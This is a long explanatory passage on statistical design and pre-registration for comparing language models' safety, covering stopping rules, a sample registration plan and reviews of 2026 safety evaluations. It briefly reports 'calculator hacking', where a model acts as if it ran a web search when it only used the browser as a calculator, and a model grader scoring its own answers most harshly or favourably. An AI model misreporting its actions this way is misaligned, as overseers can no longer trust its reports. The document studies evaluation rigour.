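Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed results before the end. Of the 38 trials for which a question about stopping rules was answered, 22 had none. Developers of language models are also tempted to analyse results early when human labels arrive gradually. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) warns against repeating an ordinary test on each new batch and stopping at the first significant result.

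### Planned looks at the data

*Group-sequential* designs allow a fixed number of tests, called looks, and lower the p-value cut-off at each one to keep the total false-positive rate at 5%. Pocock uses the same cut-off at every look: 0.0158 for five looks and 0.0106 for ten. He applies the five-look rule to a lymphoma trial of two drug combinations. Tumours shrank in 23 of 67 patients on one and 31 of 59 on the other. The final p-value was about 0.04, which would have been significant in a trial with a single test but was above the 0.0158 cut-off, so the result was inconclusive.

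The *O'Brien-Fleming* design is very strict at first and relaxes later. As *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains, its cut-off for $Z$ is inversely proportional to the square root of the information collected so far. For the log-rank test, information is measured by the number of failures, so an evaluator should schedule looks by failures instead of prompts.

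Adding interim tests can raise the maximum number of failures needed only slightly. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the protocol for a kidney trial, specifies tests after 90, 180 and 270 deaths, with significance cut-offs of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%. (The original O'Brien-Fleming formula is stricter early on, with cut-offs of about 0.05%, 1.4% and 4.5%.) A single test would have needed 263 deaths, so the two extra tests raised the maximum by seven. By the same proportion, 66 failures would become 68.

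Pocock's design makes it easier to stop early than O'Brien-Fleming's but has a higher maximum number of events. In *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test*, ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2024) compare the two for a hazard ratio of 0.7 and 80% power. A single test needs 195 events, and ten looks raise the maximum to 205 with O'Brien-Fleming and 245 with Pocock. The paper uses one-sided tests at 0.05, so its numbers are lower than the two-sided formula gives (52 events instead of 66 for a hazard ratio of 0.5). They also report that Pocock later considered his own boundary unsuitable, because it stops many trials on small samples with unrealistically large effects.

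Both designs have a fixed maximum. If the final p-value is 0.06, the evaluator can't add more prompts and test again without raising the false-positive rate. A run that fails at the first attempt finishes long before one that reaches the tenth, so the runs completed at any given moment include too many failures. Before each look at the data, it's safest to wait until both models have finished a whole batch of prompts.

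### Testing after every failure

An *anytime-valid* test controls false positives however often the evaluator checks the results and whenever they stop. ter Schure and colleagues build one from the log-rank test. After each failure, they calculate how probable it was that this model would be the one to fail, first assuming a chosen hazard ratio and then assuming equal hazards, and divide the first probability by the second. They multiply these ratios together and declare a difference once the product reaches $1/0.05$, or 20.

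If we compare two models prompt by prompt, with one run each, and choose a hazard ratio of 2, the weaker model should fail first on about two thirds of the prompts where one fails before the other. If the models are equal, each should fail first on half of those prompts. The product starts at 1. We multiply it by $\frac{2/3}{1/2} = 4/3$ each time the supposedly weaker model fails first, and by $\frac{1/3}{1/2} = 2/3$ each time the other model does. Ties and prompts where neither model fails leave it unchanged.

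If the models are equally robust, the two factors are equally likely and average 1, so the product behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, because otherwise the gambler's average money would exceed the starting amount. This result, Ville's inequality, holds for any stopping rule that doesn't depend on future data.

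To test in both directions, we calculate two products, each treating a different model as the weaker one, and average them. For the four General Harm prompts on which only Llama 3.2 failed, the products are $(4/3)^4 = 3.16$ and $(2/3)^4 = 0.20$. Their average is 1.68, far below the threshold of 20 for declaring a difference. Reaching that threshold would take 13 such prompts in a row, whereas the exact paired test with a fixed sample needs only six.

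If the true hazard ratio is 2, an evaluator who wants 80% power should plan for up to about 95 prompts that separate the models, roughly 45% more than Schoenfeld's 66. The test often stops early, though, and the average number needed is just under 60. Ter Schure and colleagues similarly find in simulations that the maximum is higher than for the ordinary test, but the average is about the same or lower. But if the two models are equally robust, the evaluator will nearly always have to run all 95.

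This lets evaluators continue after an inconclusive result, either by adding another batch of prompts or by having another laboratory repeat the comparison. Multiplying the products keeps the error rate at 5%. This guarantee doesn't depend on proportional hazards or equal groups, although a badly chosen hazard ratio reduces power.

Adding prompts to a pooled log-rank test is less straightforward, because every new prompt begins at attempt 1 after the earlier prompts have reached attempt 10. Ter Schure and colleagues warn that the guarantee can fail when subjects enter at different times and each subject's time is counted from its own entry. They allow new subjects to enter in large groups, provided the analysis treats each group as a separate stratum. Comparing models prompt by prompt also avoids the problem.

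*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) proposes a general method for tests without such a version. At every step, the evaluator calculates the probability that the planned final test would be significant if all remaining data came from two equal models. Stopping when this probability passes a threshold controls false positives. For example, if the final test has a false-positive rate of 2.5%, the probability starts at 2.5%. If the models are equal, it reaches 50% in at most 5% of studies.

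Early stopping saves less testing when the models perform similarly. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applies anytime-valid methods to accuracy scores from 395 language models on MMLU. Identifying the top three among all 395 took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were far below the top. Identifying them among only the twenty best models took 31%. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that models with similar performance may require almost the whole benchmark.

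Evaluators who can run the full set of prompts should probably do so and test once. Interim tests with O'Brien-Fleming boundaries are worthwhile if runs are expensive and the evaluator can set a maximum in advance. The anytime-valid test is better when nobody knows how many prompts will be available, or when several groups want to combine their results.

### More attempts or more prompts

An evaluator can also collect more failures by extending the horizon. In Topol's figures for Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, the first five attempts on each prompt took about 580 attempts in total and produced seven failures. The next five took about 560 and produced only three more. Using those 560 attempts on new prompts, with a horizon of five, would have produced about seven failures.

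As a rule of thumb, a longer horizon gives more failures than new prompts for the same number of attempts if the hazard at the added attempts is higher than the average number of failures per attempt so far. Here the hazard was about 0.5% and the average was 1.2%, so new prompts were the better choice. A longer horizon is better for a model that fails only late in a conversation.

If the hazard is constant, adding prompts and extending the horizon produce about the same number of failures per attempt. New prompts are then usually better because they also show whether the result holds for other requests. A longer horizon makes sense when good prompts are scarce, for instance because experts have to write them, or when the evaluator wants to know how a model withstands a persistent attacker.

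Changing the horizon after seeing the results is another way of adding data until a difference appears. An evaluator can extend the horizon midway without raising the false-positive rate if they run the anytime-valid test prompt by prompt and give both models the extra attempts on every prompt where neither has failed yet.

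## Writing and registering the plan

Readers can spot a later change to the horizon, the judge or the list of models only if the registered plan is detailed enough for a stranger to run the whole comparison from it. The sentence "we will compare the models with a log-rank test" is not detailed enough, because the stranger would still have to choose the prompts, the judge, the horizon and the pairs of models to compare.

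Writing down decisions instead of intentions takes some practice. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, watched six doctoral students fill in a registration form before training a model on survey data. One student wanted to register two versions of the task, another considered two ways of filling in missing answers, and the researchers had to remind several of them to commit to their choices. Registering two options is fine if the plan states which one is primary or that the paper will report both.

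Plans for experiments on language models have to specify more choices. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number pull an estimate towards it. She varied the model, the system prompt, the question and three other features, producing 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some versions showed stronger anchoring than people usually do, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could credibly have published any of these results.

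Under her template, researchers give the exact model version ("gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4") and the dates of access, because providers may change a model without changing its name. For models with public weights, they record a *hash* of the weights file, a string computed from the file's contents that changes if they do. They copy the prompts word for word and list the sampling settings, token limits and rules for retries and refusals. If a language model acts as judge, they also specify its version and instructions.

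A plan for comparing times to failure also needs to define how to measure time, how long to follow each run and how to treat lost runs. It names the pairs of models to compare, the test, the correction and the family of tests it covers, the sample size and the stopping rule. It should also describe a result that would count against the hypothesis. Otherwise an evaluator who expected the newer model to last longer can call a large p-value "a trend in the right direction".

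### A complete plan for four models

This plan compares four invented chat models, M1 to M4, where M4 is the successor to M3. A real plan would have an appendix with the version names, the judge's instructions and the analysis code.

| Item | What the plan says |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | M4 lasts more turns than M3 before it first gives usable help with a harmful request. We predict no direction for the other five pairs. |
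| Models | The appendix lists the exact versions. All runs take place from 2 to 6 November 2026. The program checks the model name in every reply and stops if it differs from the plan. |
| Prompts | 200 harmful requests, each with a fixed script of ten user messages. All models get the same scripts and no system prompt. A second team writes the scripts and hands them over after we register. The registration contains the hash of their file. |
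| Sampling | Temperature 1, at most 600 tokens per answer, one conversation per model and script, in random order. |
| Failure | The first answer that the judge flags and two readers confirm as usable help. The readers don't know which model wrote it. A third reader settles disagreements. |
| Clock and horizon | A turn is one user message and its answer. Every conversation runs to turn 10, even after a flag. |
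| Lost runs | After a technical error we resend the message up to three times. If that fails, we censor the conversation after its last completed turn. If the provider's filter blocks an answer, we count a refusal and continue. |
| Exclusions | None once any model has answered a script. |
| Primary tests | Log-rank test stratified by prompt for all six pairs, with exact two-sided p-values. The six tests are one family, with Holm's correction at 0.05. |
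| Effect size | Difference in RMST over ten turns, with a 95% interval from resampling the prompts 10,000 times. We also report the share of conversations that fail. |
| Sample size and stopping | 200 prompts, with about 30% of conversations expected to fail. We run no test before all 800 conversations and their labels are complete, and add no prompts afterwards. |
| Support for the hypothesis | The adjusted p-value for M3 and M4 is at most 0.05, M4 fails first on fewer prompts, and M4 has the longer RMST. |
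| Evidence against it | M3 beats M4 by the same criteria, or the adjusted p-value is above 0.05 and the whole interval for M4's advantage lies below one turn. Any other result is inconclusive. |
| Exploratory analyses | Results by topic, the hazard at each turn, results from the judge alone, weighted log-rank tests. |
| Prior knowledge | We ran M1 and M2 on 40 pilot scripts and have read M3's published safety results. Nobody has run any model on the 200 scripts. |

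The plan includes the RMST difference because the stratified test doesn't measure how much longer a model lasts. It reports the failure rates separately because RMST is the same whether a model fails at turn 10 or never fails.

Schoenfeld's formula gives 169 prompts in this situation, but even 200 is slightly too few for an 80% chance of finding a difference between two models. With 200 prompts, if one model's hazard is twice the other's and all prompts are equally hard, the planned test has roughly a 77% chance of finding the difference at Holm's strictest cut-off. If half the prompts produce all the failures, the two models more often fail on the same prompts, and the chance drops to about two thirds. Raising it to 80% would then take about 250 prompts. An evaluator who can run only 200 can still register the plan, but should include the lower figure.

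The plan can also produce a result that the evaluators don't want. If the weaker model had twice the hazard, it would fail about 0.9 turns sooner, with an interval extending about 0.5 turns to either side. If M3 and M4 are really equal, there is a more than 90% chance that the interval for M4's advantage will lie entirely below one turn, and the evaluators will then have to report evidence against their hypothesis.

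### Using a pilot without contaminating the data

Writing such a plan requires a pilot, which shows whether the program works, roughly how often the models fail and whether the judge follows its instructions. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026), which compares ways of organising documents for an AI agent, used a pilot to measure how much its quality scores varied. Given that variability, the study needed about 90 observations per version for 80% power, so the plan could be cut from 1,440 runs to 960, which still left 240 per version.

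The pilot data then have to stay out of the main analysis. Suppose M3 and M4 are equally robust, and an evaluator tries five wordings of the prompts on a pilot and keeps the one that favours M4 most. A single test on fresh data would still wrongly favour M4 2.5% of the time. If the pilot makes up a fifth of the final data, this rises to about 6%, and if it makes up half, to about 9%. (This assumes that the five pilot results are unrelated and differ only by chance.)

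Researchers sometimes break the rule even when it is in their plan. The registered plan for *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what models leave out of medical answers, excluded pilot data, but for one type of score, 540 of the 785 values in the paper came from a pilot. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the researchers planned a second phase with fresh items but then used 600 items that were already in their main dataset. Both papers disclose these departures from the plan. A simple precaution is to store the pilot prompts in a separate file and have the analysis program reject any prompt in that file.

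Evaluators can also register the plan after an exploratory stage and before a confirmatory one, as in one of the studies in *Alignment Backfire* (2026). If they register before the pilot, the plan can include rules for responding to its results. Vaccaro gives the example of switching to harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90%. For times to failure, evaluators might plan to extend the horizon from ten turns to fifteen if fewer than 10% of pilot conversations fail.

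She also wants researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried before registering. Writing fifteen drafts of a prompt is not misconduct, but readers should know about it, because the evaluator may have kept the last draft because it gave the expected result.

### Where to register

The Open Science Framework (OSF) accepts long documents and attachments. AsPredicted, run by the Credibility Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, uses a short form with fixed questions. Both time-stamp the plan, and Hofman and colleagues note that authors can publish it at once or keep it private until they are ready. The worked plan would fit on OSF with its code and appendix, but on AsPredicted it would need a link to a fixed copy of these files.

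A third way is to lock the plan in a code repository. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) asks models to work out the laws of invented worlds, such as one where force is proportional to velocity. Before each set of runs, he puts the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts into one file. He writes a hash of the content into the file's header and tags that state of the repository in Git, a program that records changes to files. Another program recomputes the hash at every later change and rejects the change if the result doesn't match the hash in the header. If Zhang finds a mistake in a criterion, he creates a new version with its own tag and leaves the old one in place.

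The locked file also sets a rule for disagreement between the judges, two language models that each grade every answer. If they disagree on more than 25% of the answers in a round, a person decides the disputed cases. Registering this rule is useful because an evaluator could otherwise call in a person only when the judges' verdicts are inconvenient.

A Git repository doesn't reliably show when a plan was written. Git takes its dates from the author's own computer, and the owner of a repository can rewrite its history. A hash doesn't solve this, because, as *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting* (2026) points out, it shows that a file hasn't changed but not when it was created. Evaluators who lock a plan in Git should therefore also deposit the file, or at least its hash, with a registry before the first run, so that there is an outside record of the date.

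After registering the plan, researchers should check that they uploaded the right file. In *Progressive Disclosure*, the author locked the plan in Git and registered it on OSF the same day, but uploaded an old draft by mistake. OSF doesn't allow later uploads to a registration, so the public version still lists 1,440 runs and lacks the pilot section, which explains the change to 960. Downloading the registered file and comparing its hash with that of the locked one takes a minute.

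Plans also need a rule for changes. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of four registered studies of a language model, permits a change to the program only if the requests, parsing, scoring and order of calls stay the same, and it requires a written note and a dry run. Any other change needs a new registration. When comparing models, the most likely problem is that a provider withdraws a version before the runs are complete. The evaluators could commit in the plan to dropping every pair with that model if this happens, but still dividing by six in the correction.

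### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Researchers register a clinical trial before treating the patients, so the data don't exist yet. But an evaluator studying a released model can run the whole study privately in an afternoon, change the judge, run it again and register the version that worked, and nothing in the registration would reveal the earlier run.

John Horton and colleagues have argued that registration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it more necessary, since cost no longer stops anyone from searching for a good result. She is right about the danger, but her remedies (a field for the pilot history, and a statement that data collection hasn't begun) depend on honesty. They help prevent self-deception and careless habits and make lying riskier, but they can't reveal an experiment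 that someone ran privately.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, restore the missing condition. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it together with a rule for which future models are eligible, waits, and runs the analysis on the first eligible model to come out. Nobody outside the company that makes it can have tuned the procedure to that model. Their template adapts the AsPredicted form, and these are its main additions:

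| Field | What to add for a language model |
|---|---|
| Data collected so far | None from the confirmatory model, because it isn't out yet |
| Hypothesis | Which model families are eligible, and a selection rule that a third party could apply to any new release |
| Outcome | The formula, and what counts as a valid answer |
| Conditions | Prompt text, sampling settings, and whether the model gets items singly or in batches |
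| Exclusions | How to treat invalid answers, and how many of them disqualify the model |
| Other | What to do if a company starts a new family or withdraws an old one |

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with 100 items each, where they knew the right answer. In one, models label peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the share written by AI should be zero. In the other, models read food diaries for two consecutive days and pick the day with fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time. They ran 20 models from four companies under 11 combinations of prompt wording, batching and sampling settings. They counted a result as manipulated if a model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

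For the reviews, 23 combinations of model and configuration gave a manipulated result, and 17 of these results (73.9%, 95% interval 54% to 88%) didn't recur when the next model got the same configuration. For the diaries, 32 of 44 (72.7%, 95% interval 58% to 84%) didn't recur.

Most of this work was retrospective, on 14 already released models. Thomas and colleagues then followed their own protocol, registering on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had given a manipulated result on the last model before the registration, and six of them did not on Grok 4.20.

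The diary results are less dramatic than the word "manipulated" suggests. With 100 diaries, a result must reach 59% to be significant in a one-sided test at 0.05, as they acknowledge, and only two of about 180 diary results did. Most of the 44 were shifts too small to publish as significant. More tellingly, a diary configuration that crossed the 53% line on one model crossed it on the next 27% of the time, compared with 24% for configurations in general, so success on the old model was almost no help on the new one. For the reviews the figures were 26% and 12%, so some of the manipulation did carry over.

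A cunning researcher would register the configuration that gave the largest effect on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often, but at least 60% of these manipulations still failed. When Thomas and colleagues looked at one company's models at a time, at least half failed, although these numbers are small. Waiting for a new model without registering a configuration doesn't prevent manipulation, because four of the six later models gave a manipulated result under at least one of the 11 configurations. A researcher could also register many plans privately and reveal only the one that worked, but AsPredicted blocks nearly identical submissions, and OSF makes registrations public after a set period.

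In their data, someone who registered on a random day would wait a median of only about ten days for the next eligible release.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes a similar approach to forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave in real use. The team registered the forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and amended them on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Thomas and colleagues date the release of GPT-5.4 to 5 March. Time zones may explain the difference, but a plan that must be registered before a release should give the hour and time zone. Outsiders can check the dates of both versions on OSF, but they have to trust the team that nobody had looked at the outcomes before the amendment.

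### When the question is about an existing model

Running the plan on a future M5 would not show whether M4 is more robust than M3. Thomas and colleagues' method suits claims about language models in general, or about whatever model a company offers next. They tested it only on tasks with two possible labels.

Waiting for a new model also makes the sample size harder to plan. If M5 fails in 5% of conversations instead of 30%, 200 prompts will produce far too few failures. The plan could set a target number of failures and a maximum number of prompts, provided that the evaluators don't run the significance test until they reach one or the other.

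For existing models, fresh prompts can partly replace a fresh model, so in the worked plan a second team writes the 200 scripts and withholds them until the plan is registered. The evaluators may have learned something from earlier private runs, but they can't have picked these scripts for the way M3 and M4 happened to answer them. If the two models are equally robust on scripts of this kind, the test keeps its false-positive rate.

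Fresh prompts don't protect against a setup that suits one model. Suppose an evaluator has privately found that a certain judge flags M3's long explanations, or that M4 does well under a certain system prompt. The advantage will reappear on the new scripts because it comes from the setup. The registered result would be statistically sound but misleading about the models' general robustness. Evaluators can reduce this risk by letting someone with no stake in the result choose the judge and settings, or by registering several judges and reporting them all. Keeping the provider's full log of requests also helps, because an auditor could then see runs that the paper doesn't mention.

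### Saying what is already known

If an evaluator has already seen some of the results, it is still worth registering the plan with an exact account of what they have seen. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) compared three models on five benchmarks to study whether models answer better when they write out their reasoning. He registered the study on OSF on 9 May 2026, when some of the runs were complete. In the registration's statement of foreknowledge, he disclosed that he had seen the accuracy of one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on the GSM8K and MMLU benchmarks but hadn't yet broken the results down by difficulty.

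This disclosure is precise enough for a sceptical reader to use. One of his hypotheses was that written reasoning helps a lot on mathematics, and he tested it with three models on two benchmarks. Excluding the one combination he had already seen leaves five, all with gains of 54 to 68 percentage points, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the result he knew. If he had written only that "some preliminary data were available", the reader would have had to discount all six.

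Kurtulush also states that he derived the hypotheses before collecting any data. Readers can't verify that, because the first dated record is the registration. An evaluator who expects to make such a claim can deposit a one-page statement of the hypotheses before the first run and register the full plan later.

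## What pre-registration has achieved so far

Pre-registration is still rare in AI safety evaluation, so most of the evidence on whether it works comes from medicine and psychology.

### Heart trials and psychology experiments

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces the practice to two sources. Medical researchers set up the first trial registries in the 1960s, but only to recruit participants. The idea of recording hypotheses in advance came from parapsychology. In the mid-1970s Martin Johnson, an editor of the new *European Journal of Parapsychology*, asked experimenters to set out their problem, hypotheses and design before they began. Registration became routine in medicine much later. The United States opened its public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and in 2005 leading medical journals began to require registration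 before a trial enrolled its first patient.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements against heart disease in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded all of the trials. A significant benefit on the main outcome was found in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%), compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on (8%).

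The later trials had named their main outcome in a registry. Twelve of them found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so almost half could have reported a success had they been free to choose their main outcome afterwards. This is better evidence than the fall, which could have other causes. For example, standard care for heart disease improved over the same decades, so new drugs had less room to improve outcomes. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out only a few such explanations, such as a change in the share of trials that used a placebo.

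Psychologists took up registration after many of their findings failed to replicate. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published its attempt to repeat 100 experiments. The result was significant in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repetitions. The journal *Cortex* had introduced *registered reports*, which reviewers accept or reject before the results exist, in 2013. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found support for the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but only 44% of 71 registered reports.

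Registration without that review seems to do much less. *Preregistration in Practice* (Van den Akker et al., 2024) compared 193 registered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. The registered studies had larger samples and more often included a power calculation, but they didn't have fewer positive results or smaller effects. One likely reason for the contrast is that journals publish registered reports whatever the results, so researchers gain little from positive ones. The kind of study also differs, since many registered reports repeat experiments that people already doubted.

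Another likely reason is that researchers often don't follow their plans. Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Dream to Reality*, checked 27 studies that had earned a "preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plan completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation and nine disclosed none. The deviations mostly concerned sample sizes, exclusions and statistical analysis. Goldacre and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, audited 67 medical trials from five leading journals and found that only nine reported their outcomes correctly. Across all 67, the trial researchers had left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so.

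Even specialists can get pre-registration wrong. In 2023 Protzko and colleagues published *High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had repeated 16 new findings and got the expected result in 86% of attempts, which the paper credited to good practices, including registration. Brian Nosek, a co-author, directs the organisation that runs the Open Science Framework. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer compared the paper with the project's records. The laboratories had registered their individual experiments, but no registration covered the analysis supporting the claim in the title, although the paper said one did. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Protzko and colleagues agreed that their statements about registration were wrong but disputed the journal's other criticisms. The reviewers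 had missed the problem, and outsiders could find it only because the project had left dated records.

### First attempts in machine learning

Machine learning researchers first tried the stricter form of pre-registration, in which reviewers assess and accept a paper before its experiments are run. Workshops at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, used it in 2020 and 2021. By 2023, Søgaard and colleagues saw no sign that such workshops had changed how the field works.

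Hofman and colleagues proposed a lighter kind of pre-registration, using a two-part form with no reviewers. Researchers fill in the first part before training a model, to fix the question, the outcome and the measure of success. They fill in the second before testing the model, to record its final version and any changes to the first part. An earlier study by Hofman and others, which predicted how widely social media posts would spread, shows why the first part matters. Accuracy was close to 100% for predicting whether a post would get at least ten reposts, but the same data explained only about 35% of the variation in the number of reposts. Very few posts reach ten reposts, so a model can score well on the first task by nearly always predicting that a post won't. A researcher who tried both tasks could publish only the first result.

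The six doctoral students who tried the form had to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. One had registered a plan to replace missing answers with the average, and the plan kept the student from switching to the most common answer, which later seemed better. When the interviewers asked what they would do if the final test went badly, three of the six described changing the model and testing it again on the same data, which the form is supposed to prevent. Five of the six saw benefits in registering. The study can show how researchers misunderstand a plan, but it had only six participants and no comparison group, so it can't measure how much a plan improves their results.

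### Three safety evaluations and their plans

Three safety evaluations from 2026 are examples of large, pre-registered studies of language models with disclosed deviations from the plan. David Gringras, a physician at Harvard, wrote two of them, and OpenAI researchers wrote the third.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* tests whether safety scores hold when a model works inside a *scaffold*, a program that calls it several times to produce one answer. Gringras gave six models 2,617 questions on bias, truthfulness, excessive refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. The first lets the model use simple tools, the second adds a critic that reviews its answer, and the third, map-reduce, splits the question into parts and combines the results. He analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 answers. The excluded answers included 2,000 to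 the sycophancy questions that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the planned Gemini 3 Pro.

The plan set a margin of 2 percentage points for calling a scaffold equivalent to direct use. The tool-using scaffold lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, with a 90% interval from 0.3 to 1.2. The effect was significant after Holm's correction but inside the margin, so Gringras could report a real difference too small to matter. A margin of 1 point would have reversed the conclusion about equivalence, so it was important to register the margin. The critic had almost the same effect on the average score. These conclusions apply only to averages over all models and questions. The critic, for example, raised truthfulness scores by 4 points.

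Map-reduce lowered the average score by 7.3 points. All 18 versions of the analysis in Gringras's main robustness check found a significant effect, but the effect may have little to do with safety. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up the questions. In an unregistered follow-up, Gringras asked the same safety questions with and without options, and this alone changed scores by about 5 to 20 points. Registration had prevented him from picking a convenient analysis, but it couldn't establish what the scores measured.

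The sycophancy questions had a more basic fault. The registered set contained items such as whether the model uses self-attention, which test what a model knows about itself rather than whether it flatters the user. Gringras noticed this after early data collection had begun. He registered an addendum with 500 new questions in which the user expresses an opinion, and kept the old ones as a control for factual knowledge. The repair was sensible, but it affects how much weight one result deserves. He confirmed only one of his four predictions about particular benchmarks, that the critic would reduce sycophancy. The reduction was 2.1 points, measured on the questions he chose later. A sceptical reader would want to compare the date of the addendum with the dates of the runs.

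His log lists nine deviations, four of which he resolved by following the plan after all. The most worrying of the rest is a configuration error that limited all answers to 1,024 tokens, although the plan allowed 2,048 for scaffolds. He also replaced the planned statistical model with a simpler one and ran far fewer versions of the analysis than planned. In the second phase, which reused old questions instead of fresh ones, he ran none of the registered tests and reports only descriptive results.

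*IatroBench* measures harm from what models leave out of medical answers. Six models answered 60 clinical questions ten times each, and 44 of the questions form pairs in which a patient and a doctor ask about the same problem. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the doctor a schedule for slowly reducing a sedative but refused to give it to the patient. On a scale from 0 to 4, omissions were on average 0.38 points worse for patients than for doctors across the five models Gringras could compare.

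He published a table that sets each registered analysis beside the one he ran, which lets readers see where the difference matters:

- The plan called for a separate test of the gap for each model, and three of the five were significant after Holm's correction. The headline p-value of 0.003 comes from a combined test that he added.
- He reports that all six models leave out significantly more than a set threshold. With the registered analysis, only five do, because GPT-5.2 has a p-value of 0.08.
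- Doctors were supposed to check the main grader, and he would have revised its instructions if agreement was too low. He never ran this check.

The missing check is the most serious of these. The main grader, Claude Opus 4.6, also graded its own answers. It gave itself the largest gap of any model, 0.65 points, but a second grader, Gemini 3 Flash, put that gap at 0.06. Two doctors graded 100 answers, but they used the second grader's instructions, and the main grader had scored only seven of those answers. On those seven, the main grader's scores averaged 1.43, while the doctors' averaged 0.14 and 0.00. Seven answers are too few to prove much, and the doctors' instructions were more lenient, but the check was meant to catch this kind of disagreement. The general finding is better supported than the result for Opus, because the second grader also found an average gap (0.22 points, with an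 interval from 0.10 to 0.36), though mostly in answers from Llama 4.

Two of the eight registered hypotheses were not supported. One was that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between patients and doctors. With only five models, the correlation had to be about 0.9 to reach significance, and it was 0.10. A power calculation would have shown in advance that the test was very unlikely to reach significance.

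In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the OpenAI team took real conversations with an earlier model, had the unreleased GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the counts to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. They predicted that their forecasts would beat two simpler ones. The first assumes that nothing changes from the previous model, and the second relies on prompts that OpenAI had selected because they caused trouble before. The team's results changed as they revised the work:

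| Forecasts | p-value against "nothing changes" | p-value against selected prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Amended on 20 April, before the team saw any outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the team saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The amendment came from making the simulation more realistic, and it changed the forecasts but not the hypotheses or the tests. After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors in the registered figures: a mistake in the code for the selected-prompts forecast, and a copying error that gave the previous model's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Both errors had made OpenAI's own method look better.

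A paper that included only the middle row would have reported a clear success against the selected prompts. The final 0.047 is still below 0.05, but the team says nobody should call it confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The comparison with "nothing changes" gave no support at any stage. The worst single forecast was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. This behavior was 21 times as common as predicted.

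A third prediction was that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of replies, and the team found none. This result relies on the plan's assumption that the search would detect any misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. The only evidence for that assumption is one earlier case, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which the same kind of search would have found.

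None of these three evaluations compares how long models resist failure. The closest is an exploratory measure in *IatroBench*, the number of tokens before an answer gives its first usable medical instruction. Of the 3,600 answers, 98 gave no such instruction, and the reported averages seem to leave these out. GPT-5.2 wrote 86 of them, about one in seven of its answers. Nearly all its empty answers had reached the output limit, so a survival analysis would treat them as censored at that limit. Leaving them out can make a model look faster than it is, just as averaging only over failures makes a model look weaker.

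### The dispute over registration

In *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer proposed pre-registration for research on natural language processing. They wanted reviewers to judge plans before the results existed, so that negative results would have the same chance of publication as positive ones. They also hoped researchers would feel less pressure to rush out a result first. Søgaard and colleagues responded with a dialogue in which an invented philosopher, Zeny, defends pre-registration to another, Socart, who doubts it.

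Socart's main worry is that registration discourages exploration. His example is a 2019 study of multilingual BERT, an early language model, which found that the model could transfer what it had learned between languages, even ones with different scripts, and that this worked best between languages with similar structure. The researchers could hardly have listed these findings in advance. Zeny replies that exploratory work needn't register. Socart answers that if registered papers earn more trust, supervisors will steer their students towards safe, confirmatory projects. His concern about careers is reasonable, but exploratory and confirmatory work can support each other. For example, calculator hacking was an unexpected discovery in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI could then register a forecast of how often it would happen in GPT-5.4.

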